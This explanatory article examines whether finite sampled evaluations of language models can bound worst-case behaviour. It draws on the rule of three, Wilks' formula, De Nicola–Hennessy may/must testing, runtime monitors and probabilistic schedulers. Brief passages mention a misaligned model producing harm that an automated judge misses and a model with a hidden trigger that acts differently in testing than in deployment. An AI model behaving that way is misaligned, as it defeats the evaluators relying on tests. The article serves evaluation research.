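# Whether sampled evaluations of stochastic AI systems capture worst-case behaviour

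## What a finite number of runs can show

A stochastic system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally work this way, and developers evaluate them by running them many times and counting how often something goes wrong. This is a good way to learn how a model usually behaves, but safety questions are often about how badly it could behave, and the count covers only the runs the developers made. Statisticians and engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed, and their mathematics applies to them with little change.

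A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the query (the user's input) and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single query has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. One run, meaning one execution of the model on one query, produces one response.

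A judge, which may be a list of banned words, a second model or a human reader, then decides whether that response is a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that one run on a given query produces a failure the query's elicitation probability. Most of the difficulty comes from the many queries whose elicitation probability is small but not zero.

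### Three claims and three worst cases

People who test such a model may want to claim that some run fails, that few runs fail, or that no run fails. A single bad transcript establishes that some run fails, and no amount of later good behaviour undoes it. Clean runs can support the claim that few runs fail, up to a margin that anyone can calculate. They cannot establish that no run fails, because a model that fails once in a billion runs will produce a thousand clean ones almost as reliably as a model that never fails. (Process theory, a branch of computer science, has its own words for the gap between some runs and every run: may and must.)

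"Worst case" is also ambiguous. It can mean the worst response that has any nonzero probability. It can mean the most dangerous query, whose risk Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk and define as the highest elicitation probability among all the queries of a deployment. It can also mean at least one failure across the deployment. They call the probability of this, when the model answers each query once, the aggregate risk. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

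Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. In a deployment of a million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%, for reasons worked out below. If instead one query fails 63% of the time and the rest never fail, the aggregate risk is the same, but the worst-query risk is also 63%. A developer who finds the bad query in the second deployment can do something about it, whereas in the first the risk is spread evenly across all the queries.

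### The bound from clean runs

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To turn this into a bound, find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It is standard in medicine, where doctors need an upper bound on how often a side effect occurs even if no cases appeared in a trial. For a language model, 3,000 clean runs give 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001.

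The 95% means that if p were above 0.001, this many runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 0.001, which would depend on what one believed about p before the test. Some papers report a slightly looser bound for the same data. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact method that splits the 5% between the two ends and so gives an upper bound of roughly 3.7/n.

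Even a respectable bound leaves a lot of room at scale:

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Clean runs needed | Failures this rate allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 |

Up to a million failures remain possible after 3,000 clean runs. The true number may be far lower or zero, but the test gives no way to tell. Most published safety tests are smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to widely used collections of harmful prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.001 would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time, and all 520 in AdvBench 59% of the time. At 95% confidence, a clean run through AdvBench shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174.

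A test of 520 runs with no failures is strong evidence about common failures but close to no evidence about rare ones. Kaur compares how strongly different results favour a lower failure rate over one twice as high. If the two candidate rates are 0.5% and 1%, 520 clean runs favour the lower by a factor of about 14. Even 519 clean runs and one failure favour it by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, 520 clean runs favour the lower by a factor of only 1.3.

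The meaning of p depends on how the tester chooses the queries. If all 3,000 runs use one query, the bound applies only to that query's elicitation probability. If the tester draws 3,000 queries at random and runs each once, the bound applies to the average elicitation probability over the population of queries. In the second case, 3,000 clean runs don't usefully bound the worst-query risk, because the average can be below 0.001 even if the model fails every time on some queries, provided that those queries make up less than a thousandth of the population.

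### From a failure rate to a deployment

If each query fails with probability one in a million and users send a million queries, the expected number of failures is one. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The average is still one because some deployments of this size have more than one failure, which offsets the 37% that have none.

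In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give this example and equate the probability of at least one harmful response with the expected number of harmful responses, writing both as 1. The two are approximately equal only when the expected number is well below one. Their practical point still holds, because a model with this failure rate does average one harmful response per million queries. The chance of at least one failure reaches 95% at three million queries, as the rule of three gives.

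By this rule, a tester needs about three clean runs for every query in a deployment to show in advance, with 95% confidence, that the deployment will average no more than one failure. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed systems receive billions a day. Because more testing does not make up a difference that large, the researchers try to extrapolate beyond the sample.

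### The largest value seen

Many tests produce a number rather than a pass or a fail, such as how harmful a response is on a scale from 0 to 100, or the peak temperature in a simulated reactor accident. The largest value seen over many runs gives an upper bound on a percentile of the possible results, but not on the worst case.

Consider the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of runs stay below. The chance that 59 independent runs all stay below it is 0.95^59, or 4.85%. So 59 runs give 95% confidence that the largest value seen is at or above the 95th percentile. (With 58 runs the chance of missing is 5.1%, just too high.) In general, let ε be the share of possible runs that may still exceed the largest value seen, and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. The number of runs N must then satisfy

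N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Setting ε to 0.001 and δ to 0.05 gives 2,995, as in the table. Both results come from the same calculation, with "exceeds the largest value seen" replacing "fails".

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out limits of this kind in the 1940s, and nuclear engineers now rely on them. Simulating a reactor accident takes a lot of computing, so a method that needs only 59 simulations is attractive. Porter, in *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, adds that it fits well into the existing regulations. The method tends to give cautious estimates. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tried it on a case where the true 95th percentile was 1.645 and got 2.313, about 41% too high.

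Control engineers reached the same formula while working on a different problem. A controller should keep a machine stable for every value that the machine's uncertain physical properties might take, but finding the worst combination can be computationally intractable. In 1996 Tempo, Bai and Dabbene proposed drawing combinations at random and taking the worst one found. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008) restates their formula for the number of samples, which Khargonekar and Tikku had found independently, and proves that it holds even when the measured quantity jumps between values. The formula contains no term for the number of uncertain properties, so a machine with fifty of them needs no more samples than a machine with two. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes software that applies the method, under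 the name "worst-case performance estimation", to the DEMETER satellite.

The formula limits how many runs lie above the largest value seen, but not how far above it they lie. A dangerous condition that arises in 1% of cases has a 55% chance of being absent from all 59 runs. Pal and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, call it a remarkable weakness of the nuclear method that repeating the whole procedure can easily produce a higher limit. For a quantity that varies continuously, a second batch of 59 runs has, by symmetry, a 50% chance of producing a higher maximum than the first. A single run after the first 59 has a 1 in 60 chance of exceeding their maximum, and a billion more runs would almost certainly include one that exceeds it.

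### What the bounds assume

All of these formulas assume independent runs. Test prompts often are not independent, because people write them in families of templates and paraphrases, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the others. Kaur estimates the effect with a standard correction from survey statistics. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. The correction is only approximate, but correlation always makes a record with no failures more likely at any given failure rate, so such a record is weaker evidence that the rate is low.

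Repeated runs also raise the question of whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the published documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The documentation reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, but not how many of the 1,640 sampled responses, five per prompt, were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but a reader can calculate a failure rate only per prompt.

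The runs must also come from the distribution that the model will face in use. If failures cluster in a kind of query that users send constantly but the test almost never includes, the model can pass the test and still fail often in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of word overlap, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. This gap is only limited evidence against the benchmarks, because they are meant to resemble attacks rather than ordinary conversation, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

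The distribution also includes the sampling settings. Most systems have a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and found no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. A bound calculated at 0.7 would not have carried over to 1.0.

Finally, these conclusions depend on the judge being accurate. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 3,000 runs with no detected failures support a bound of 0.002 rather than 0.001. A false alarm can undermine a claim that some run fails, because that claim may rest on a single transcript. Angell and colleagues, who use a language model as the judge, list its fallibility as a limitation and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge misses. Kaur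 notes that the judge's rule defines what counts as a failure, so a stricter judge changes the failure rate p itself.

### Why "never" is almost always false

The remaining meaning of worst case is the worst response with any probability at all. For a language model in its basic form, this worst case is always the same and uninformative.

The model gives each token a score z, which can be any number, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. An exponential is always positive, so in exact arithmetic no token ever gets probability zero, a property that *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats as a drawback and tries to remove. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Vieira, Liu and colleagues point out in *Language Models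 over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) that such a model therefore gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, including strings that could not occur in its training data.

Training also encourages a model to leave a little probability on every word. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the penalty for a word in the training text grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero.

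So the statement "this model will never output that text" is false for almost any text short enough for the model to output, though it may be true in practice. If each token in a 100-token text has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the whole text has a probability of 10^−500, and nobody will ever see it. If the worst case includes every output with nonzero probability, it is equally bad for a careful model and a reckless one, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

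Developers can change this by excluding unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and gives the rest zero probability. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Under either method, a text becomes impossible if any of its tokens falls outside the permitted set at its position. Lowering the temperature shrinks small probabilities but does not eliminate them unless the temperature is set to zero.

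However, cut-offs select tokens by probability rather than harm, so they can exclude ordinary words and still allow a dangerous answer in predictable ones. When a document begins with "Donald", the model GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, and Hewitt and colleagues note that top-p sampling at 0.95 then excludes every other continuation. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that, across five open models, top-k with k = 50 excluded about 8% of the tokens that human writers had chosen, and top-p at 0.95 excluded about 4%. A cut-off does make it possible for "no run fails" to be true of a language model, but confirming it would require examining which responses remain possible, and a count of clean runs does not show this.

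## May and must: De Nicola and Hennessy's tests for nondeterministic processes

Whether "no run fails" is true depends only on which runs are possible, not on how probable they are. In the early 1980s, computer scientists developed a theory of such claims for programs whose parts run at the same time. The result of such a program can depend on which part acts first, and the program's description usually specifies neither the order nor the probability of each order. Such a choice is called nondeterministic.

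In *Testing Equivalences for Processes*, De Nicola and Hennessy (1984) wanted to define when two nondeterministic programs behave the same way. An ordinary sequential program can be described by a function from inputs to outputs, and two programs with the same function are interchangeable. A concurrent program may have many possible outputs for one input, and a function loses much of that information. De Nicola and Hennessy proposed that two programs are equivalent if they pass the same tests. They then had to decide what passing means when the same program can pass a test on one run and fail it on another.

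### Observers and result sets

De Nicola and Hennessy call the program under test a process and whatever tests it an observer, which is usually another program that interacts with the process. As the two run together, they move through a finite or infinite sequence of states, called a computation. The set Comp(o, p) contains every computation that observer o and process p can produce together. Some states count as successful, and a computation succeeds if it reaches one.

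A computation fails if it stops before reaching success (deadlock) or runs forever without reaching it (divergence). It also fails if, before any success, it enters a state whose behaviour the description leaves undefined.

Their first example is a program that takes a natural number and either outputs a number and halts or runs forever. For each pair (n, m), an observer gives the program the input n, waits for it to halt and checks whether the output is m. The computation then moves to a successful state if the output is m and to a deadlocked state otherwise.

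The result set R(o, p) then records which outcomes are possible. It contains ⊤ if at least one computation in Comp(o, p) succeeds, and ⊥ if at least one fails. Since there is always at least one computation, the result set is {⊤}, {⊥} or {⊤, ⊥}. It carries no information about how often each outcome occurs. The two central definitions follow directly:

- p may satisfy o if R(o, p) contains ⊤, so that success is possible.
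- p must satisfy o if R(o, p) is exactly {⊤}, so that failure is impossible.

In plainer words, the process may pass the test or must pass it.

### Two drinks machines

Suppose a flexible machine takes a coin and then offers both tea and coffee. A committed machine decides, at the moment it takes the coin, which one of the two it will offer. In the notation of CCS, the small language for communicating processes that De Nicola and Hennessy used, a dot means "and then" and a plus sign separates alternatives:

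flexible = coin.(tea + coffee)

committed = coin.tea + coin.coffee

The observer, written coin.tea.ω, inserts a coin, asks for tea and then reports success (ω). An action happens only when the machine and the observer are both ready for it.

The flexible machine takes the coin and then offers both drinks. The observer is ready only for tea, so the machine serves tea and the observer reports success. No other computation is possible, so the result set is {⊤}.

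Inserting the coin can put the committed machine in either of two states. In one, it offers tea and the test succeeds. In the other, it offers only coffee while the observer waits for tea, so neither can move and the test fails. The result set is therefore {⊤, ⊥}. Both machines may pass the test, but only the flexible one must pass it.

The two machines differ in whether the customer or the machine chooses the drink. An observer that accepts either drink can't detect this difference, because it gets {⊤} from both. The logs don't show it either, because both machines log every completed sale as "coin, tea" or "coin, coffee".

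### Three attitudes to possible failure

De Nicola and Hennessy used the two definitions to rank processes in two preorders, which are rankings that allow ties and can leave some pairs unranked. In the may preorder, q ranks at least as high as p if q may pass every test that p may pass. The must preorder is the same with "must" in place of "may". Two processes tie in both preorders exactly when they have the same result set for every observer, which is the equivalence they were looking for.

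The drinks machines rank equally in the may preorder, but the flexible machine ranks higher in the must preorder, so they are not equivalent. Amadio (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Operational methods in semantics* that the may preorder sets what an implementation is allowed to do and the must preorder sets what it is required to do. It may pass only tests that its specification may pass, and it must pass every test that the specification must pass. If the specification describes the committed machine, an engineer can build the flexible one, which does nothing new and meets every requirement. An engineer can't build the committed machine from a specification of the flexible one, because a customer who wants tea may not get it.

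Behind the two preorders are different ways of ranking the result sets themselves. De Nicola and Hennessy took three of these from the theory of powerdomains, the mathematics of ordering sets of possible outcomes:

| Ordering | Ranking of the result sets | Attitude to possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hoare | {⊥} lowest; {⊤, ⊥} and {⊤} tie above it | It doesn't matter, provided success is possible |
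| Smyth | {⊥} and {⊤, ⊥} tie; {⊤} above them | It is as bad as certain failure |
| Egli-Milner | {⊥}, then {⊤, ⊥}, then {⊤} | It is better than certain failure and worse than certain success |

The Hoare ordering gives the may preorder, the Smyth ordering gives the must preorder, and the Egli-Milner ordering combines them. In *Testing Equivalence vs. Runtime Monitoring*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues call nondeterminism angelic under the may reading, as if every open choice were made so that the test succeeds. Under the must reading, it is usually called demonic. A worst-case analysis takes the demonic reading whenever the tester wants the test to succeed.

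### What a run can prove

One successful run proves that a process may pass a test, because the run is itself an example of the success in question. One failed run proves that it is not the case that the process must pass. In the other direction, runs prove nothing, because Comp(o, p) may always contain an outcome that has not come up yet. (Evaluations that run an agent k times make the same distinction when they count a task as solved after one success, or only if all k attempts succeed.)

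The rule of three doesn't help here because it needs a fixed failure probability p, and a nondeterministic choice has no probability until someone adds one, or adds a scheduler that makes the choice. The committed machine could serve tea to its first thousand customers and coffee to everyone after them, and still match its description. A thousand successful tests therefore give no bound on the chance that the next one fails.

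To conclude from runs that a process must pass a test, a tester needs a further assumption. One run is enough if the process and observer can produce only one computation together, and twelve are enough if they can produce exactly twelve and the tester can force each in turn. The alternative is to analyse the process's description. For processes with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide both preorders exactly, but Aceto and colleagues note that these problems are PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

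The best-known statement of this limit is in Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, which says that testing can be very effective at showing the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". His earlier talk *On the reliability of programs* gives the arithmetic. Dijkstra's university had a computer that multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 per second, trying each of them once would take about 30,000 years. He proposed using the program's internal structure to prove it correct, instead of treating it as a black box.

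Dijkstra's multiplier was supposed to give the same answer every time, and if it did, one run per input would be enough. But running a nondeterministic process once on every input doesn't show that it must pass.

### When the observer looks for harm

An observer can report success on seeing anything, including something the tester hopes never to see. Suppose it sends a query to a language model and reports success if the response contains working instructions for a weapon. "The model may pass" then means that the model can produce the instructions. The developer's safety claim is that it cannot, so a single success refutes the claim.

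*The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (2010) explains this reversal. If the success signal marks a failure, may testing can be used to test safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The resulting ranking is exactly the reverse of the may preorder, so a process ranks higher if there are fewer tests it may pass. Must testing corresponds to liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

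A developer who wants a model to be both useful and harmless makes two claims about all its possible runs. Every run must produce a good answer, and none may produce a harmful one.

The upside-down ranking is of little use for language models that sample from the full softmax distribution, because any two with the same vocabulary and length limit tie on every test for a particular text.

### Runs that never end

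A failed run refutes "must" only if the tester can recognise the failure. The tester can easily recognise a wrong answer but not a divergence, where the process runs forever. In *Process Behaviour*, Cerone and Hennessy (2010) describe a test as a run to completion in a test harness, the software that starts a process and records what it does. A divergent run never completes, so any practical harness needs a time limit. When the limit expires, a process that would have answered a second later looks the same as one that would never have answered.

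A harness that records a timeout as a failure therefore tests whether the process succeeds within the time limit. This may well be what users care about, and one slow run is enough to show that the process doesn't always succeed in time. But a slow run doesn't show that the process fails De Nicola and Hennessy's "must" test, which sets no deadline. Deadlock raises the same difficulty, because from outside it also appears only as a lack of output.

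Divergence, in which a process's internal activity never ends, limits which tests the process must pass. Amadio gives the example of an observer that takes one internal step without interacting with the process, then reports success. Every process may pass this test, but a process must pass it only if its internal activity always ends. Otherwise, the process can run forever without the observer ever taking its step. Cerone and Hennessy state the general rule that if a process can diverge from the start, there is no test that it must pass, except those in which the observer can report success immediately.

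### The case for fair testing

Rensink and Vogler (2005), in *Fair Testing*, object that must testing is too strict for some ordinary engineering. A program may repeatedly check whether a device is ready while it waits for it, and a communication protocol may resend a message each time the network loses it. Both contain a loop that could in principle run forever, so both fail must tests, although engineers assume the loop will end.

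Rensink and Vogler illustrate the problem with two small processes, here called Retry and Trap. Retry can go round an internal loop any number of times, and on every round it can leave the loop and perform action a. At the start, Trap either performs a or enters a loop with no exit. Must testing treats the two alike because both can diverge, even though a always remains reachable in Retry and can become permanently unreachable in Trap.

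Their alternative is should-testing. A process passes if, at every point of every run, the observer has reported success or still can. Retry passes the test for a, and Trap fails it. Rensink and Vogler prove that, for processes and tests with finitely many states, passing is equivalent to success in every fair run. A run is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also takes each exit from that state infinitely often. A run in which Retry loops forever keeps returning to a state with an exit to a but never takes that exit, so the run is unfair and doesn't count.

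Researchers took a long time to find a fair definition that also works for components of larger systems. Suppose one machine switches between offering tea and offering coffee each time someone presses a button, while another picks one drink at the first press and sticks to it. Under an earlier fair definition, acceptance testing, the two machines are equivalent as long as the observer can see the presses. If the presses are hidden inside the machine, they are no longer equivalent, because the switching machine can always still get to tea but the sticking machine may not. An engineer who swapped one "equivalent" component for the other could therefore change how the whole system behaves. Should-testing avoids this by distinguishing the machines even when the presses are visible.

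Fairness is an assumption about how nondeterministic choices will be resolved, and no finite test can confirm it. It is reasonable for a network that loses messages at random, but not for one where an attacker can block every retransmission. It is also reasonable for a language model that has no length limit and samples from the full softmax distribution. Such a model could in principle go on forever without drawing the end marker, so it fails the must-test for finishing its response. But it passes the should-test, because the end marker remains possible at every step.

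### What a monitor can detect

The same questions come up for runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a running system and give a verdict on whether it has a certain property. In Aceto and colleagues' basic setting, a monitor sees only the actions the system performs. It can accept, reject or end without a conclusion, and it can't take a verdict back.

They prove that these monitors capture exactly the may preorder. Process q ranks at least as high as p exactly when every monitor that can accept p can also accept q, and every monitor that can reject p can also reject q. This is equivalent to q being able to perform every sequence of actions that p can. The drinks machines can perform the same sequences, so no basic monitor can tell them apart.

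To capture the must preorder, a monitor also has to detect refusals. A process refuses an action if it can't perform it and has no internal step left that might change this. A monitor that detects refusals can wait for the coin, then reject the machine if it refuses tea. It can reject the committed machine but never the flexible one. Aceto and colleagues prove that monitors that follow a sequence of actions and then check for refusals at the end capture the must preorder exactly. Monitors that could also check for refusals along the way would distinguish between processes that must testing does not.

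The theorem assumes that the process never diverges and has only finitely many possible next steps at any point. It also concerns what a monitor can reject over all possible runs. In a run where the committed machine selects tea, even a monitor that detects refusals has nothing to report.

An ordinary log doesn't record refusals, because it lists only what happened, not what could have happened. A language model's transcript is a log of this kind. The probabilities that the model computes at each step show which other tokens it could have drawn and which ones a cut-off excluded.

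A single run may not be enough to show even what a process can do. Cerone and Hennessy prove that no may test picks out exactly the processes that can do both a and b as their first action. If such a process may pass a test, then a process with only a, or a process with only b, may pass it too, since one run follows only one branch. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, let monitors combine several runs of the same system, motivated partly by systems whose logic comes from machine learning and is poorly understood. Two runs are enough to show that a server can begin either by receiving a query or by closing the connection, since both runs start from the same state. For properties that can be monitored this way, the paper also shows how to use the form of the property to work out the number of runs required.

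After the first action, combining runs becomes less reliable. One run of "coin, tea" and one of "coin, coffee" do not show that a drinks machine ever offers both at once, because the coin may have led to a different state each time. Achilleos and colleagues make the same point about a server that receives a query and then either answers it or allocates memory. The monitor can conclude that one state allows both only by assuming that the earlier action is deterministic, meaning that it always leads to the same state or an equivalent one. They consider this assumption reasonable for some actions, for instance when a single thread receives all queries.

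A language model with fixed weights and settings meets this assumption, apart from small numerical differences between runs, because the query and the text so far determine the probabilities of the next token. If two responses to the same query begin with the same words, the model was in the same state when they diverged, so a tester can combine them. An agent that works with files or databases may not meet it, because their contents can differ between two runs even if the transcripts so far are identical.

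## Testing processes that mix random and nondeterministic choice

Many systems combine random choices, which have fixed probabilities, with choices that have no probabilities. A network may lose 1% of its messages at random, while the connected computers may send them in any order. An AI agent draws its tokens at random, but the text it reads next may come from a website that someone else controls. A bound from clean runs covers only the random choices in such a system, and De Nicola and Hennessy's theory covers only the choices without probabilities.

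In 1992, Wang and Larsen extended may and must testing to processes with both random and nondeterministic choice. Their definitions compare two processes over every possible test, but Wang and Larsen left open how to do this without checking infinitely many tests. Deng, van Glabbeek, Hennessy et al. (2008) solved this problem for processes without loops in *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*.

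### One success probability for each scheduler

In this model, a process in a given state can take one or more actions, each of which leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The process's description leaves the choice of action open. A scheduler is a rule that makes this choice in every state the process reaches, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Once a scheduler is fixed, only random choices remain, so the process passes a given test with a definite probability. Different schedulers may give different probabilities, so the outcome of a test is a set of probabilities.

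Deng and colleagues calculate this set by working backwards from the end of the test. A successful state has the set {1}, and a state where nothing more can happen has the set {0}. If a state has several possible actions, its set contains the numbers from all of them. If a random choice leads to several states, the resulting set contains every probability-weighted average that can be formed by taking one number from each state's set.

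In the may preorder, q ranks at least as high as p if, on every test, q's highest success probability across schedulers is at least as high as p's. The must preorder compares the lowest success probabilities instead. If a process and its test make no random choices, every scheduler gives a success probability of either 0 or 1, and the preorders reduce to the original definitions. The highest probability is then 1 exactly when the process may pass, and the lowest is 1 exactly when it must.

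Castiglioni (2018), in *Trace and Testing Metrics on Nondeterministic Probabilistic Processes*, also considers schedulers that choose between actions at random. These add intermediate success probabilities but cannot change the highest or lowest, because an average always lies within the range of the values averaged. Castiglioni also measures how far apart two processes are, since even a tiny change in one probability, perhaps only a measurement error, can stop them being equivalent. If the observer reports success on seeing harm, the highest success probability is the worst-case failure rate. A developer can then ask whether the real system exceeds the specified rate by more than some tolerance.

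### The prize machine

Georgievska and Andova (2010), in *Testing Reactive Probabilistic Processes*, describe a machine with two buttons, heads and tails. The machine secretly makes a fair random choice of which button wins a prize, and the user then presses one. The user's chance of winning is obviously 1/2. In probabilistic may and must testing, however, the scheduler picks the button after the machine has made its choice, and it can pick a different button in each case. This gives four schedulers:

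| Button pressed if heads wins | Button pressed if tails wins | Probability of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/2 |
| tails | tails | 1/2 |
| heads | tails | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 |

The possible success probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the machine instead makes its random choice only after the user has pressed a button, there are two schedulers, one for each button, and both win with probability 1/2. No user could tell the two machines apart, but they are not equivalent under the theory because their highest and lowest success probabilities differ. Deng and colleagues give a more abstract example with the same two sets of outcomes, {0, 1/2, 1} and {1/2}, and also conclude that the test distinguishes the processes.

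Georgievska and Andova regard this as a fault in the theory, because the values 0 and 1 arise only if the choice of button depends on a random outcome that the user cannot know. They use a different definition of testing, under which both machines give exactly 1/2.

*Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) describes the same problem in computer security. In its example, a receiver picks one of two senders at random, accepts that sender's message and announces "ok". The announcement is the same in both cases, so it should not reveal the sender. But if two attackers are waiting for it, a scheduler with access to the receiver's random choice can deliver it to one attacker if the first sender was picked and to the other if the second was. Anyone who sees which attacker reacts then knows the sender. The protocol is sound, and the leak comes entirely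 from the scheduler. The paper's remedy is to label the steps of a process and let the scheduler choose only by label, so that it cannot distinguish steps with the same label.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying approach to probabilistic testing equivalences*, avoided schedulers by describing directly how a probability distribution over states changes as the process runs. Their theory covers may testing and fair testing but not must testing, and they believe it agrees with the definitions of Deng and colleagues.

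The right scheduler depends on what the person or program making the open choices can know. A chatbot's user writes each message after reading the model's earlier replies, so a scheduler representing the user should have access to those random outcomes. If the provider hides the model's intermediate reasoning, the scheduler should not have access to it. Allowing unrestricted schedulers still gives a valid upper limit on harm, because they include all the restricted ones. But the limit can be useless, as in the prize machine, where it allows for a user who wins every time.

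### Two coins

Suppose a scheduler picks one of two coins for each run of a system. The run fails 0.1% of the time with the first coin and 50% of the time with the second. During testing, the scheduler always picks the first.

A million test runs would produce about 1,000 failures, which puts the first coin's failure rate between about 0.094% and 0.106% with 95% confidence. A billion more runs would make this estimate more precise but would not detect the highest failure probability, which is 50%.

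The second coin is hard to find because nothing makes the scheduler's choices in testing resemble its choices in use. They can differ simply because the system is tested at night, when fewer people use it, but a model with a hidden trigger can produce the same pattern. If the coin were merely rare, with the scheduler picking it at random in 1% of runs, the overall failure rate would be about 0.6%, and a few thousand runs would show that something was wrong.

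### When repeated runs are enough

Engineers who test nondeterministic software often make the complete-testing assumption, which holds that repeating an input sequence some finite number of times will reveal every response the implementation can give to it. If the assumption is true and they have repeated the sequence enough times, a record without failures shows that the implementation must pass.

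Testers cannot tell from the assumption how many repetitions are enough, and they cannot confirm the assumption from the runs themselves. It is false for the two coins if the scheduler picks the second coin only after testing ends. It is more plausible if the engineers control whatever makes the choices.

In *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*, Kim Larsen and Arne Skou studied processes that respond to each action with fixed probabilities, and assumed that no possible branch has a probability below some known minimum. With this assumption, a tester can calculate how many runs are enough. If the minimum is 1%, the chance of missing a given branch in n runs is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 1% at n = 459. A state can have at most 100 such branches, and 917 runs are enough to observe all of them with 99% confidence.

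The number of runs needed grows quickly when a failure requires several steps. A path through three branches of 1% each has a probability of one in a million, so a 99% chance of seeing it takes about 4.6 million runs. A tester who can save the process's state after each branch and restart from it can look for one branch at a time, using 459 runs for each. This takes 1,377 runs in total and has a 97% chance of finding all three branches. But it works only if the tester knows which branches to follow, and with 100 branches at each step, there are a million possible three-step paths.

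Without a cut-off, language models have no useful minimum token probability. The least likely of 50,000 tokens can have a probability of at most 1 in 50,000, and it usually has far less. A cut-off such as top-p sampling at 0.95 can create a minimum. Just before top-p adds its last token, more than 5% of the probability remains, and that token is the most likely of those left, so with 50,000 tokens its probability must be above one in a million. At that minimum, it could take 4.6 million runs to have a 99% chance of seeing a given token at least once.

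Even with a much higher minimum probability for each token, a whole response could still be extremely improbable. If a developer excluded every token with a probability below 1%, a particular 100-token text could still have a probability of 10^−200. A harmful behaviour usually covers many different texts, so its elicitation probability may be much higher than that of any one of them, but the minimum for a single token gives no useful lower limit on it.

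### Comparing frequencies with a specification

*ioco theory for probabilistic automata* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2015) sets out a method for testing whether a system matches the probabilities in its specification when the system also has nondeterministic choices. The tester runs the system many times, resetting it before each run, and records each run's sequence of inputs and outputs. The system must then pass two checks.

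One check fails the system if it produces even a single output that the specification does not allow. The other compares how often each sequence occurred with how often it should have occurred. Gerhold and Stoelinga show why the second check is needed with the example of a music player that should shuffle songs evenly. A player that chooses one song nearly all the time passes the first check because it never produces a forbidden output, but its frequencies are clearly wrong.

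Their numerical example is a fair coin tossed 100 times, with a 5% limit on the chance of rejecting a correct system. The smallest range around 50 that meets this limit is 40 to 60 heads, so a sample with 42 heads and 58 tails passes, while one with 38 heads and 62 tails fails. The test is not very sensitive at this sample size, since a coin that lands heads 45% of the time would still pass in roughly 86% of samples.

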